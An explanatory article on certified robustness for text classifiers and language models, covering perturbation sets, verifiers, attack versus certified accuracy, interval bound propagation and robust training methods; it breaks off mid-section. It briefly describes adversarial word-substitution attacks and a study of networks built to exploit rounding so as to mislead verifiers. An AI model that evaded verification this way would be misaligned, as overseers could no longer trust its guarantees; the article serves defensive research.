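# Provable robustness and explanation for language models: what can be guaranteed and where the guarantees fail

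## What a guarantee about a text model says

A guarantee about a text model is a proof that the model's output has a stated property for every input in a defined set, or for a stated share of them. The models range from small classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative, or mail into spam and legitimate, to the large language models behind chatbots. Most of the proof techniques come from image recognition, where researchers found that very small alterations can change a neural network's answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. In text, the alteration may be a typo, a synonym or a reworded question.

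### From text to scores

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 tokens long if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. In models used today, a common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is split into several. A mistyped letter can therefore replace one token with three, so a proof that covers changing one token doesn't necessarily cover changing one letter.

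Each token has a number, which the model uses to pick a column from a large table. The column is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token inside the network. Transformers, the usual design, add a second vector for the token's position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. The network then does arithmetic on continuous quantities, although text can only change in discrete steps, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty with proofs about text.

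The last step depends on whether the model is a classifier or a generator. A classifier computes one score for each class. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A generator computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns those scores into a next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the probability that the next token is "the" becomes 0.77.

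A classifier runs once and outputs one of a few labels, while a generator runs once per token and each output becomes part of the next input. A small shift in an early token distribution can change the rest of the text, and two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts. A guarantee about a classifier can rest on one comparison of scores, but a guarantee about a generator must either cover the whole distribution of possible texts or fix the rule for picking tokens.

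The two jobs overlap, because a generator can also classify text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt contains a sentence followed by "The sentiment of the sentence is:" or similar words, and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next token. A proof about that comparison is a proof about a large language model, but it does not cover the open-ended text that the same model writes for users.

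### Robustness and explanation

A robust model gives the right answer when the text changes in ways that should not matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if it preserves the expected answer and everything needed to reach it. They applied typos, stray spaces, padding characters and paraphrases to six sets of multiple-choice questions. The worst word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5% on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 9.3% for GPT-5, two commercial models from 2025 that now have successors. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so it may do better in ordinary use. Paraphrases lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4%, which could mean that it is robust to them or that the language model that wrote them made the questions easier. Searching for harmful edits in this way can only set an upper bound on a model's robustness, and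 a guaranteed lower bound requires a proof.

An explanation identifies what an output depended on. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive. One kind of explanation scores each word's contribution to the label, with "superb" presumably scoring highest. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe these scores as heuristic estimates and contrast them with explanations that logically imply the decision. In this example, a logical explanation could be that the label stays positive as long as "superb" is kept and the other words are replaced only from a stated set. This is a robustness claim with some words held fixed, so the methods for checking robustness can prove or refute it. Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation inside the network, is a separate question.

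### The parts of a guarantee

Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the general form as a pair of conditions: for every input that satisfies the precondition, the model's decision must satisfy the postcondition. For the robustness of a classifier f on an input x with the right label y, this becomes

for every x′ in B(x): the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is y.

B(x) is the perturbation set, the precisely defined collection of altered inputs that the claim covers. *Robustness* has no definite meaning until this set is specified. One common choice for text uses edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the set of radius r as all texts within edit distance r of the original, and notes that certificates become tighter if only one type of edit is allowed, such as substitutions. A certificate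 restricted to substitutions, however, does not cover a text with a word deleted.

A guarantee also includes a quantifier, which specifies whether the property holds for every member of the set, for most members, or only on average. If the proof relies on random sampling, the guarantee includes a confidence level, which is the probability that the procedure does not certify something false. Every guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as that the program in the proof and the program on the server compute the same numbers.

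If a classifier correctly labels a 20-word review positive, and each word can be kept or replaced with one of three synonyms, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, variants of the review. A machine that classifies a million variants a second would take 13 days to test them all. For a 40-word review, it would take 38 billion years. Testing every variant is impractical, so proving a claim about all of them requires reasoning about many at once.

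Testing 688 independent random variants without a failure supports, with 99.9% confidence, the weaker claim that more than 99% of variants pass. If 1% or more of the variants failed, the probability that n such tests would all pass would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one in a thousand at n = 688.

| Part | "Every variant" | "99% of random variants" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one classifier with fixed weights | the same |
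| Input | one 20-word review | the same |
| Property | the label stays positive | the same |
| Perturbation set | all 4²⁰ combinations of synonyms | the same |
| Quantifier | every member | at least 99% of members, all equally likely |
| Confidence | no sampling, so no error rate | 99.9%, over the random draws |
| Assumptions | the proof describes the deployed program | the same, and the draws are independent and uniform |

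In the last column, the 99% refers to the variants, while the 99.9% refers to the testing procedure, which would pass a classifier with too many failures at most one time in a thousand.

The weaker claim allows for 11 billion variants that turn the label negative, and someone who wants a wrong label needs only one. A uniform draw changes 15 of the 20 words on average, so the 688 tests would almost certainly miss every variant with only one or two changed words. The set has 60 variants with one changed word and 1,710 with exactly two, together less than two billionths of the total. All of these could turn the label negative without being detected, yet they are the closest to the original and the ones a person is most likely to type.

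An average-case claim is weaker still, because the average can be taken over different reviews as well as different variants. A classifier that is right on all variants of 99 reviews and wrong on all variants of the hundredth has an average accuracy of 99%. Averages can also obscure large differences between prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older example in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best.

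Guarantees over a population of inputs have the same limitation even when they are theorems. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a marginal guarantee, which limits the rate of false approvals over all inputs but does not establish anything about any single input. Its tables for image classifiers also divide that rate by the share of inputs approved, which gives the share of approvals that are false. If the overall rate is 1% and the method approves only 20% of inputs, 5% of the approvals are false.

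Careful empirical papers limit their claims to the inputs tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies decisions by large language models. The researchers had another model rewrite each of 285 prompts once, and kept the 262 rewrites that two further models accepted as equivalent to the originals. Across the four models tested, they detected no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour they were studying, but they add that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

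### Sound, complete and vacuous

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a perturbation set and tries to prove the property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls a proof method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound verifier never misses a violation but may raise false alarms. Neither quality is much use alone, because even a program that never proves anything is sound, for example.

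Some models are simple enough to allow both. Suppose the review classifier adds up one number per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The review scores 6.0, and no synonym lowers a word's contribution by more than 0.2. Twenty substitutions can then lower the total by at most 4.0, to 2.0, so the label stays positive for all 1.1 trillion variants. The proof takes 80 look-ups, one for each word and synonym. The method is also easy to make complete by adding up the lowest available number at each position. If that total is zero or less, the words chosen form a variant that changes the label.

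This shortcut doesn't work in a neural network, because the words interact. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the task as finding the smallest margin, over the perturbation set, between the score of the right class and the score of any other. If that margin is above zero, no variant can change the label. Finding it exactly is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known algorithm explodes as the network grows. Most practical verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If it is negative, either a harmful variant exists or the bound was too loose, and an incomplete verifier cannot tell which.

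At the extreme, a bound can be vacuous, meaning that it is correct but too weak to exclude anything of interest. For example, a proof might show that the probability of "positive" stays between 0.01 and 0.99 over all variants of the review, a range that is compatible with either label.

Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic verification from probabilistic verification, which may wrongly certify an input with a small, chosen probability. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, therefore do not call probabilistic verifiers sound, and put the usual error rate at 0.01%. The two papers also use the answer "true" differently. For Li and colleagues it means that the verifier has certified the input, while for Casadio and colleagues it means that the region contains an input with the output in question. Under the second convention, an engineer who asks about a wrong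 label wants the answer "false".

Many methods report a distance instead of a yes or no. The maximal safe radius is the largest distance from the input within which the decision never changes. It is usually too hard to compute, so a verifier supplies a certified radius that is no larger. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for large language models, measures its radius in substituted words. A radius of 2 for the 20-word review would cover the original and the 1,770 variants nearest to it. Running the model on all of them is feasible and would already be a proof, but theory becomes necessary as the radius grows.

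### Three ways to fail

A guarantee can fail because one of its premises is false, because its bound is vacuous, or because it proves the wrong property.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a correct proof about a network can be false of the deployed version because the proof rests on a false premise. The verifiers it examines bound the output a network would have under exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware's precision and the order in which it adds the numbers. The researchers built networks that detect these details and use them to mislead the verifier, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to deceive, so the result does not estimate how often such guarantees fail for ordinary networks.

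Vacuous guarantees are common but easy to spot, because the useless number appears in the result. Li and colleagues report that for networks without special training, verifiers either take a long time to run or return trivial bounds. The usual remedy is to train the network so that proofs about it become easier, so the guarantee often applies to a different model from the one people wanted to use.

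A proof of the wrong property is harder to notice, because the proof itself can be valid. Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that must disclose, when asked, that it is not human. A classifier identifies the questions that call for disclosure, and a verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of embedding space around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such a region correspond to sentences, so the proof may cover very little that a user could type. The region may also include sentences that mean something else. Asked to rephrase the question, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the region, the verifier has proved that the classifier will always wrongly treat it as a question about whether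 the chatbot is human.

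## Measured robustness and proved robustness

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it labels every version in the perturbation set correctly. Running every version is impractical, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on this figure.

Attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack searches for a harmful edit to each test input, and the attack accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the search. Each failure is a specific text that the model mislabels, which anyone can confirm by running the model. The search may miss harmful edits to the remaining inputs, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

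The figure from below is the certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has a proof covering the whole perturbation set. Inputs without a proof may be robust as well, so with a sound verifier this figure can only be too low. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The gap between measured and proved robustness is the share of inputs for which there is neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness. Both figures must refer to the same model, test inputs and perturbation set. For example, a certificate against two substitutions and an attack that makes ten edits don't give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

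### One experiment measured from both sides

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, reported both figures for small classifiers trained on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their perturbation set allows every word in a review to change at once, each to one of up to eight similar words, provided that a language model does not assign the replacement a much lower probability in context. The median number of variants per review is 10³¹, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that kept 60 altered versions of a review and altered and recombined them over 40 rounds. Their verifier used interval bound propagation, the subject of the next section. The attack and the verifier ran on the same 1,000 randomly chosen test reviews.

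The researchers compared three training methods. Ordinary training uses the reviews as they are. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of them. Certified training also lowers a computed upper bound on the loss (the training error) that any variant could cause. They repeated the comparison on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

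| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, recurrent network (LSTM) | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention network | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

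*Attack accuracy / certified accuracy, in per cent, from Jia and colleagues.*

Take the convolutional network, which applies small filters to runs of neighbouring words. After certified training, 742 of the 1,000 reviews have a proof that covers all their variants. Another 250 are known failures, because the network misread the original or the attack found a harmful variant. Only 8 are undecided, so the true figure for these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. (For IMDB reviews in general there is a sampling margin of about 2.7 points either way.)

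After data augmentation, the same design has 3 reviews proved robust, 648 known failures and 349 undecided reviews, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues point out that a stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or the bounds might be loose, and that it is impossible to tell which from the two figures alone. With ordinary training there are 921 known failures, which are enough to show that the network is brittle without any proof, whereas high accuracy under attack would not be enough to show that a network is robust.

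The table does settle the ranking of the methods. In every row, the certified accuracy after certified training is higher than the attack accuracy after data augmentation, so no better attack could reverse the order. On SNLI, the attention network's attack accuracy differs by only 2.9 points between the two training methods, which would be weak evidence for the ranking without the proofs.

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered reviews) from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

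A high certified accuracy can also result from a quirk of the perturbation set. The rule allowed no replacements for words outside a list of 50,000, so a network could be certified as robust if it based its predictions on words that an attacker couldn't change. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted all words outside the list from the reviews.

### Random edits and chosen edits

For data augmentation, Jia and colleagues drew four variants of each training review uniformly from its perturbation set, gave them the original's label, and trained on the enlarged collection as usual. This procedure does no search and computes no bound. It checks the network on five texts out of perhaps 10³¹ for each training review, and on none for a new review, so it cannot yield a certificate. They tried up to 64 copies per review, which helped somewhat but never brought accuracy under attack close to that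 of certified training.

Unlike the copies, an attacker's edits are not random. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a transformer from 2018. They took 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT classified correctly and searched for harmful substitutions affecting at most a quarter of the words. The search succeeded for 89.9% of the reviews and changed 4.5 words on average. The average review in the collection has 215 words.

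They then drew 5,000 random variants for each of 1,000 test reviews, again with at most a quarter of the words changed. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT labelled more than nine in ten of the variants correctly. With 5,000 draws, the estimate for a single review is within 2.5 percentage points of the true share with 99.5% confidence. So BERT labels nearly all variants of most reviews correctly, even though most reviews have at least one nearby variant that it mislabels.

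Simple arithmetic shows how random sampling can miss a label change that an attacker would find. Suppose that changing a label takes four particular replacements, and that a random variant changes a quarter of the words, each to one of five candidates. Each of the four replacements then appears with probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and all four appear together in one draw out of 160,000. Five thousand draws would miss that combination about 97% of the time. An attacker who can see the model's scores can use them to choose which words to change first, rather than relying on chance. Long reviews probably contain many such combinations, enough for a search to find one but still a small share of the total.

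Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful variants are ordinary mistakes that happen to be rare, which would explain why BERT copes with real-world noise. They treat a writer's choice among synonyms as uniformly random. Real writers have habits, so the typical variant of a review may be easier or harder to classify than a randomly drawn one. They also took their measurements on a small classifier, so the results do not establish that current large language models show the same pattern.

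If the number of changed words has a fixed limit, the number of variants grows only polynomially with the length of the text, and for limits of a few words Yang and colleagues ran the model on all of them. BERT kept the right label under every one-word substitution for 87% of the IMDB reviews they tested, under every change of up to two words for 74%, and under every change of up to three words for 62%. Attack accuracy and certified accuracy are the same here, because a review counts as robust only after all its variants have been checked. At three words, certifying one review took almost two hours on average. Short texts did much worse. On SNLI, only 29% withstood every one-word substitution and 6% every change of up to four words.

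### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random copies with chosen ones. At each step the program searches the perturbation set of a training text for the variant with the highest loss, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on that variant. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

the average over training texts x of max loss(x′, y; θ), with x′ ranging over B(x),

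where y is the right label. The inner maximum is as hard to compute for text as true robust accuracy is, so the program uses whatever its search finds. That gives

loss found by the search ≤ worst loss in the set ≤ computed ceiling.

Adversarial training lowers the loss found by an attack, which can be small even when the true worst-case loss is large. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which limits how large that loss can be. This is why only certified training leads naturally to certificates, although a verifier may be able to certify a network however it was trained.

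In images the search can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Words don't change by small amounts, and Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because a full search at every training step would have been too slow. Other researchers move the embeddings instead, to points that may not correspond to any word. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) found that most published defences for text use adversarial training, in which it includes data augmentation. The evidence for all these defences is attack accuracy, and stronger evaluation has repeatedly lowered the robustness that earlier papers reported (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026).

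### Penalties for sensitivity and for excess information

Some training methods have a mathematical motivation but do not guarantee anything about the model they produce. Most of them add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the loss.

SMART, from Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalises sensitivity to small movements of the input. The penalty is

R(θ) = average over training inputs x of max D(f(x̃), f(x)), with x̃ within distance ε of x,

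where x is the embedded text and D measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. If R(θ) were zero, the prediction would not move at all within distance ε of any training input. The paper connects this with local Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change near a point, but does not prove a robustness theorem from it.

The penalty falls short of a guarantee in three ways. The researchers approximate the maximum with a single gradient step, which can only underestimate it. The penalty is an average over training inputs, so it does not bound the maximum for a new text. And they set ε to 0.00001 per coordinate, which is presumably far less than the distance from a word to its nearest synonym.

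Jiang and colleagues did measure improvements. On ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, SMART raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 51.9% to 56.9%. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, it raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. However, SMART also discourages training steps that change the model's predictions abruptly. Without the sensitivity penalty, BERT still scored 70.8% on RTE, so the gain there is hardly evidence that smoothness was responsible.

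Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, start from mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A. Let Y be the label, Xᵢ the word in position i, Tᵢ its embedding and T all n embeddings together. The core of their objective is to maximise

I(Y;T) − nβ Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ),

so that the embeddings retain what matters for the label and as little else about the words as possible. The constant β sets the balance. A further term ties the vector for the whole sentence to words that a trial attack on the embeddings affects neither too much nor too little.

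This method does have a robustness theorem. Write X′ and T′ for the altered words and their embeddings, and K for the number of values an embedding can take. Then

|I(Y;T) − I(Y;T′)| ≤ B₀ + Σ [B₁ K^(1/2) I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)^(1/2) + B₂ K^(3/4) I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)^(1/4)] + two similar terms for X′ and T′.

It assumes that K is finite, that the same word always gets the same embedding, and that each altered word's embedding lies within distance ε of the original's. The penalty lowers I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ), which lowers the right-hand side.

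The left-hand side is a difference in information about the label, not in accuracy. If an attack turned every positive prediction negative and every negative one positive, the altered embeddings could still contain full information about the label, with a gap of zero, while the classifier was wrong every time. For a label with three possible values, the bound is also vacuous above log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because the label contains at most that much information and the left-hand side can never exceed it. The constants B₀ to B₄ depend on the text length, on ε and on the distribution of texts, and the theorem comes without numerical values for them. B₀ remains even if every other term vanishes.

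Another difficulty is that the penalty is supposed to reduce I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ), which falls only if different words share a vector. If each word has its own fixed embedding, the embedding identifies the word completely, and I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) equals the full uncertainty about the word wherever the vectors lie. Jia and colleagues considered giving the same embedding to all words connected by a chain of similar words, but found that this would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang and colleagues report that InfoBERT improves accuracy on several adversarial data sets, which supports it as a training method but doesn't show that the theorem explains the gain.

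### Worst-group training

The next two methods concern a different weakness, reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not where people use the model. In MultiNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" and "nothing" appear mostly in pairs labelled as contradictions, so a classifier can score well by looking for them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. Of the 206,175 training pairs, the smallest group had 1,521. Instead of the average loss they minimised the loss of the worst group:

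min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss on g).

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low true loss on every group therefore keeps a low average loss however the proportions of the groups change. This guarantee covers a set of text distributions, not altered versions of one text, and it bounds only the average loss.

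The argument requires that someone has identified the groups in advance and that future data consist of the same groups. It also requires low loss on new data, which low training loss does not ensure. BERT could fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so its worst training loss was nearly as small as its average one, and worst-group training had little left to improve. Its accuracy on the worst group of test pairs was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with worst-group training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7%, and worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Their proof that the training algorithm converges covers only convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that if one group has many more wrong labels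 than the others, the method may fit the errors.

### When the causal direction decides

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) begins with a property of individual texts. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text the author would have written if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except on a set of texts with probability zero. This is a robustness claim over a perturbation set of texts, most of which were never written.

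Since those texts do not exist, the researchers derived a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer decides on a rating and then writes, an invariant predictor's output is independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the correlation comes from a hidden common cause, the output is independent of Z over all texts. The conditional penalty, used in the first case, compares predictions for different values of Z within each label. The marginal penalty, used in the second, compares them over all texts.

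A classifier that relies on the wrong feature can fail when the data changes. In an invented example, a website lists only the most popular horror films, so 800 of its 1,000 horror reviews are positive, compared with 200 of its 1,000 comedy reviews. A classifier that uses only opinion words is right for 75% of the reviews in each category. One that uses only genre is right for 80%, so ordinary training will select it. If the website changes its policy and the proportions swap, the genre classifier's accuracy falls to 20%, while the opinion classifier's stays at 75%.

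Here the rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right choice. In both genres, the opinion classifier calls 75% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative ones positive, so its conditional penalty is zero. But it calls 650 horror reviews positive (600 correctly and 50 wrongly) and only 350 comedy reviews (150 correctly and 200 wrongly). Its marginal penalty is not zero, because these rates, 65% and 35%, differ. A classifier that ignores genre could remove this difference only by calling good and bad reviews positive equally often, which would make it useless. To remove the difference and still be useful, a classifier would need a higher threshold for horror than for comedy, and so would depend on genre.

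When the causal direction is reversed, the marginal penalty is the right one to use instead of the conditional penalty. Suppose readers vote on whether product reviews are helpful, and half of the 1,000 favourable reviews and half of the 1,000 unfavourable ones are detailed. Readers find detailed reviews more helpful. They also vote favourable reviews helpful more often, because book buyers are both happier with their purchases and more generous with votes. The shares voted helpful are 90% for detailed favourable reviews, 70% for detailed unfavourable ones, 30% for short favourable ones and 10% for short unfavourable ones. A classifier that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, so its marginal penalty is zero. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 75% of the favourable ones (450 of 600)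 and 87.5% of the unfavourable ones (350 of 400). The conditional penalty would therefore push the classifier away from relying on detail alone, which is the desired behaviour.

Veitch and colleagues also proved that the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss remains the best invariant predictor after the spurious correlation changes, provided that the causal structure and the overall share of each label stay the same. When the text causes the label, the theorem needs further assumptions, including that the correlation is purely spurious. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. A non-invariant predictor may do better even in the worst case, unless the correlation is purely spurious and some further conditions hold.

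The theorems do not establish that the trained network is invariant. A penalty of zero is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because it constrains the distribution of outputs and not the output for each text. A network could favour horror in some reviews and comedy in others, with the effects cancelling out. The penalty also cannot be used to check whether the analyst assumed the right causal direction.

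In experiments with BERT on Amazon reviews, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On the data where the label causes the text, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than no penalty did. The pattern was similar on MultiNLI, whose annotators received a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably, while the marginal penalty did not improve it.

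Veitch and colleagues also created the correlation themselves by altering the words "the" and "a", so that each review had exactly one counterfactual version. The best model with the conditional penalty changed its prediction between the two versions for 1.4% of the reviews, and the best with the marginal penalty for 2.8%. These figures are exact for the reviews tested, because the perturbation set was small enough to check in full.

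## Certificates that bound the network's computation

A verifier can run the network once on the whole perturbation set instead of testing every version of a review. For each number an ordinary run computes, the verifier computes a range that contains every value the number can take. If the right class still has the higher score in the worst case the final range allows, no permitted edit can change the label.

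### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, the simplest version of this idea, keeps only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each number.

Jia and colleagues first find the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate among the word at each position in the text and its permitted substitutes. For each position, these ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its substitutes. The box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, which makes a proof harder to find but doesn't make it unsound.

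Each type of operation then has a rule that turns the ranges of its inputs into a range for its output.

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, Wx + b | W⁺l + W⁻u + b | W⁺u + W⁻l + b |
| ReLU, max(0, x) | max(0, l) | max(0, u) |
| Product, xy | lowest of the four products of the ends | highest of the four |
| Softmax weight of word c | exp(l_c) / (exp(l_c) + Σ exp(u_j)) | exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)) |

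W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weights, and the sums run over all words j other than c. A linear layer's output is lowest when positive weights multiply the lower ends of the input intervals and negative weights multiply the upper ends. Attention gives each word a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the words' values. A word's weight is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible. The rules for linear layers and ReLU came from image recognition. Jia and colleagues added the rules for products and softmax, which are both used in attention.

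Suppose a classifier reads the review "great film", where "great" may become "good" or "superb", and "film" may become "movie". Each word has an embedding with two coordinates, p and q, from which the classifier computes an attention score 2p and a value 2p − q. It then takes the weighted average of the two words' values and subtracts 0.5. If the result is above zero, it labels the review "positive".

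| Word | p | q | Attention score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| superb | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| movie | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

In the first word's box, p ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and q from 0.1 to 0.3. The linear rule gives the word an attention score from 1.6 to 2.4 and a value from 1.3 to 2.3. The second word's attention score is between −0.2 and 0.2, and its value is between −0.4 and 0.1.

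The softmax rule bounds the first word's weight between exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.2)) = 0.802 and 0.931, and the second word's weight between 0.069 and 0.198. By the product rule, the first word contributes at least 0.802 × 1.3 = 1.043 and the second at least 0.198 × (−0.4) = −0.079. The final score is therefore at least 1.043 − 0.079 − 0.5 = 0.464, which is above zero, so the label stays positive for all six variants.

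Testing six variants one by one would be just as quick. But the interval calculation takes a single pass however many variants there are, because adding substitutes affects only the initial box.

The calculation consists of operations that ordinary training can differentiate, so a program can also train the network to make the bound better. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over the box),

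summed over the training texts. They start with κ at zero and the boxes shrunk to single points, then gradually raise κ and expand the boxes to full size. The network also learns a transformation of the word vectors, which it applies before the boxes are drawn. This lets training arrange similar words so that a box fits tightly around them. The certified accuracies above 60% in the previous section came from this procedure.

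### Where the looseness comes from

In the example, the true lowest score is 0.559, for "good movie", while the bound is 0.464. The bound is lower because it combines the attention score of "film" with the value of "movie", and no word has both.

The simplest example of the same error is x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic computes the lower bound as 0 − 1, the lowest first term minus the highest second term, and the upper bound as 1 − 0, the highest minus the lowest. It returns the range from −1 to 1 because it doesn't track that both terms are the same number.

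Attention uses the same numbers repeatedly. If both words in the example had a fixed value of 1, the weighted average would always be 1, because the weights add up to 1. But multiplying and adding the ranges gives 0.802 + 0.069 = 0.871 at the lower end and 0.931 + 0.198 = 1.129 at the upper end, because this treats the weights as if they could all shrink or all grow together.

Attention makes the bound looser still in a transformer, because each attention score depends on two words. The network computes one vector, the query, from one word and another, the key, from the other word, then multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each sum has 64 terms. The interval rule finds the worst case of each term separately, so the bound may use "good" for a word in one term and "superb" for the same word in the next.

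Recurrent networks have this problem in a different form. They read a text one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the state, after each word. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and each update rotates the pair by 45 degrees. A rotation doesn't enlarge anything, and after eight updates every point is back where it started. But each update makes the interval box √2 times wider, because the rotated square must fit inside a new upright box. The box is 16 times too wide after eight updates and 1,024 times too wide after 20, and a film review can require hundreds of updates.

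### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation bounds each number from below and above by linear functions of the input. For x − x, both bounds on each term are x itself, so the bounds cancel and the result is exactly 0.

Curved functions need an approximation, such as one straight line above the exponential and one below it. For a product xy, the bounds follow from the ranges of the two factors. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so neither can their product, and multiplying it out gives

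xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The same argument with u_y − y in place of y − l_y gives an upper bound. The verifier ends up with a linear function of the input that is never above the score margin. If the input can move up to a distance ε, the lowest value of this function is its value at the original text minus ε times the length of its coefficient vector.

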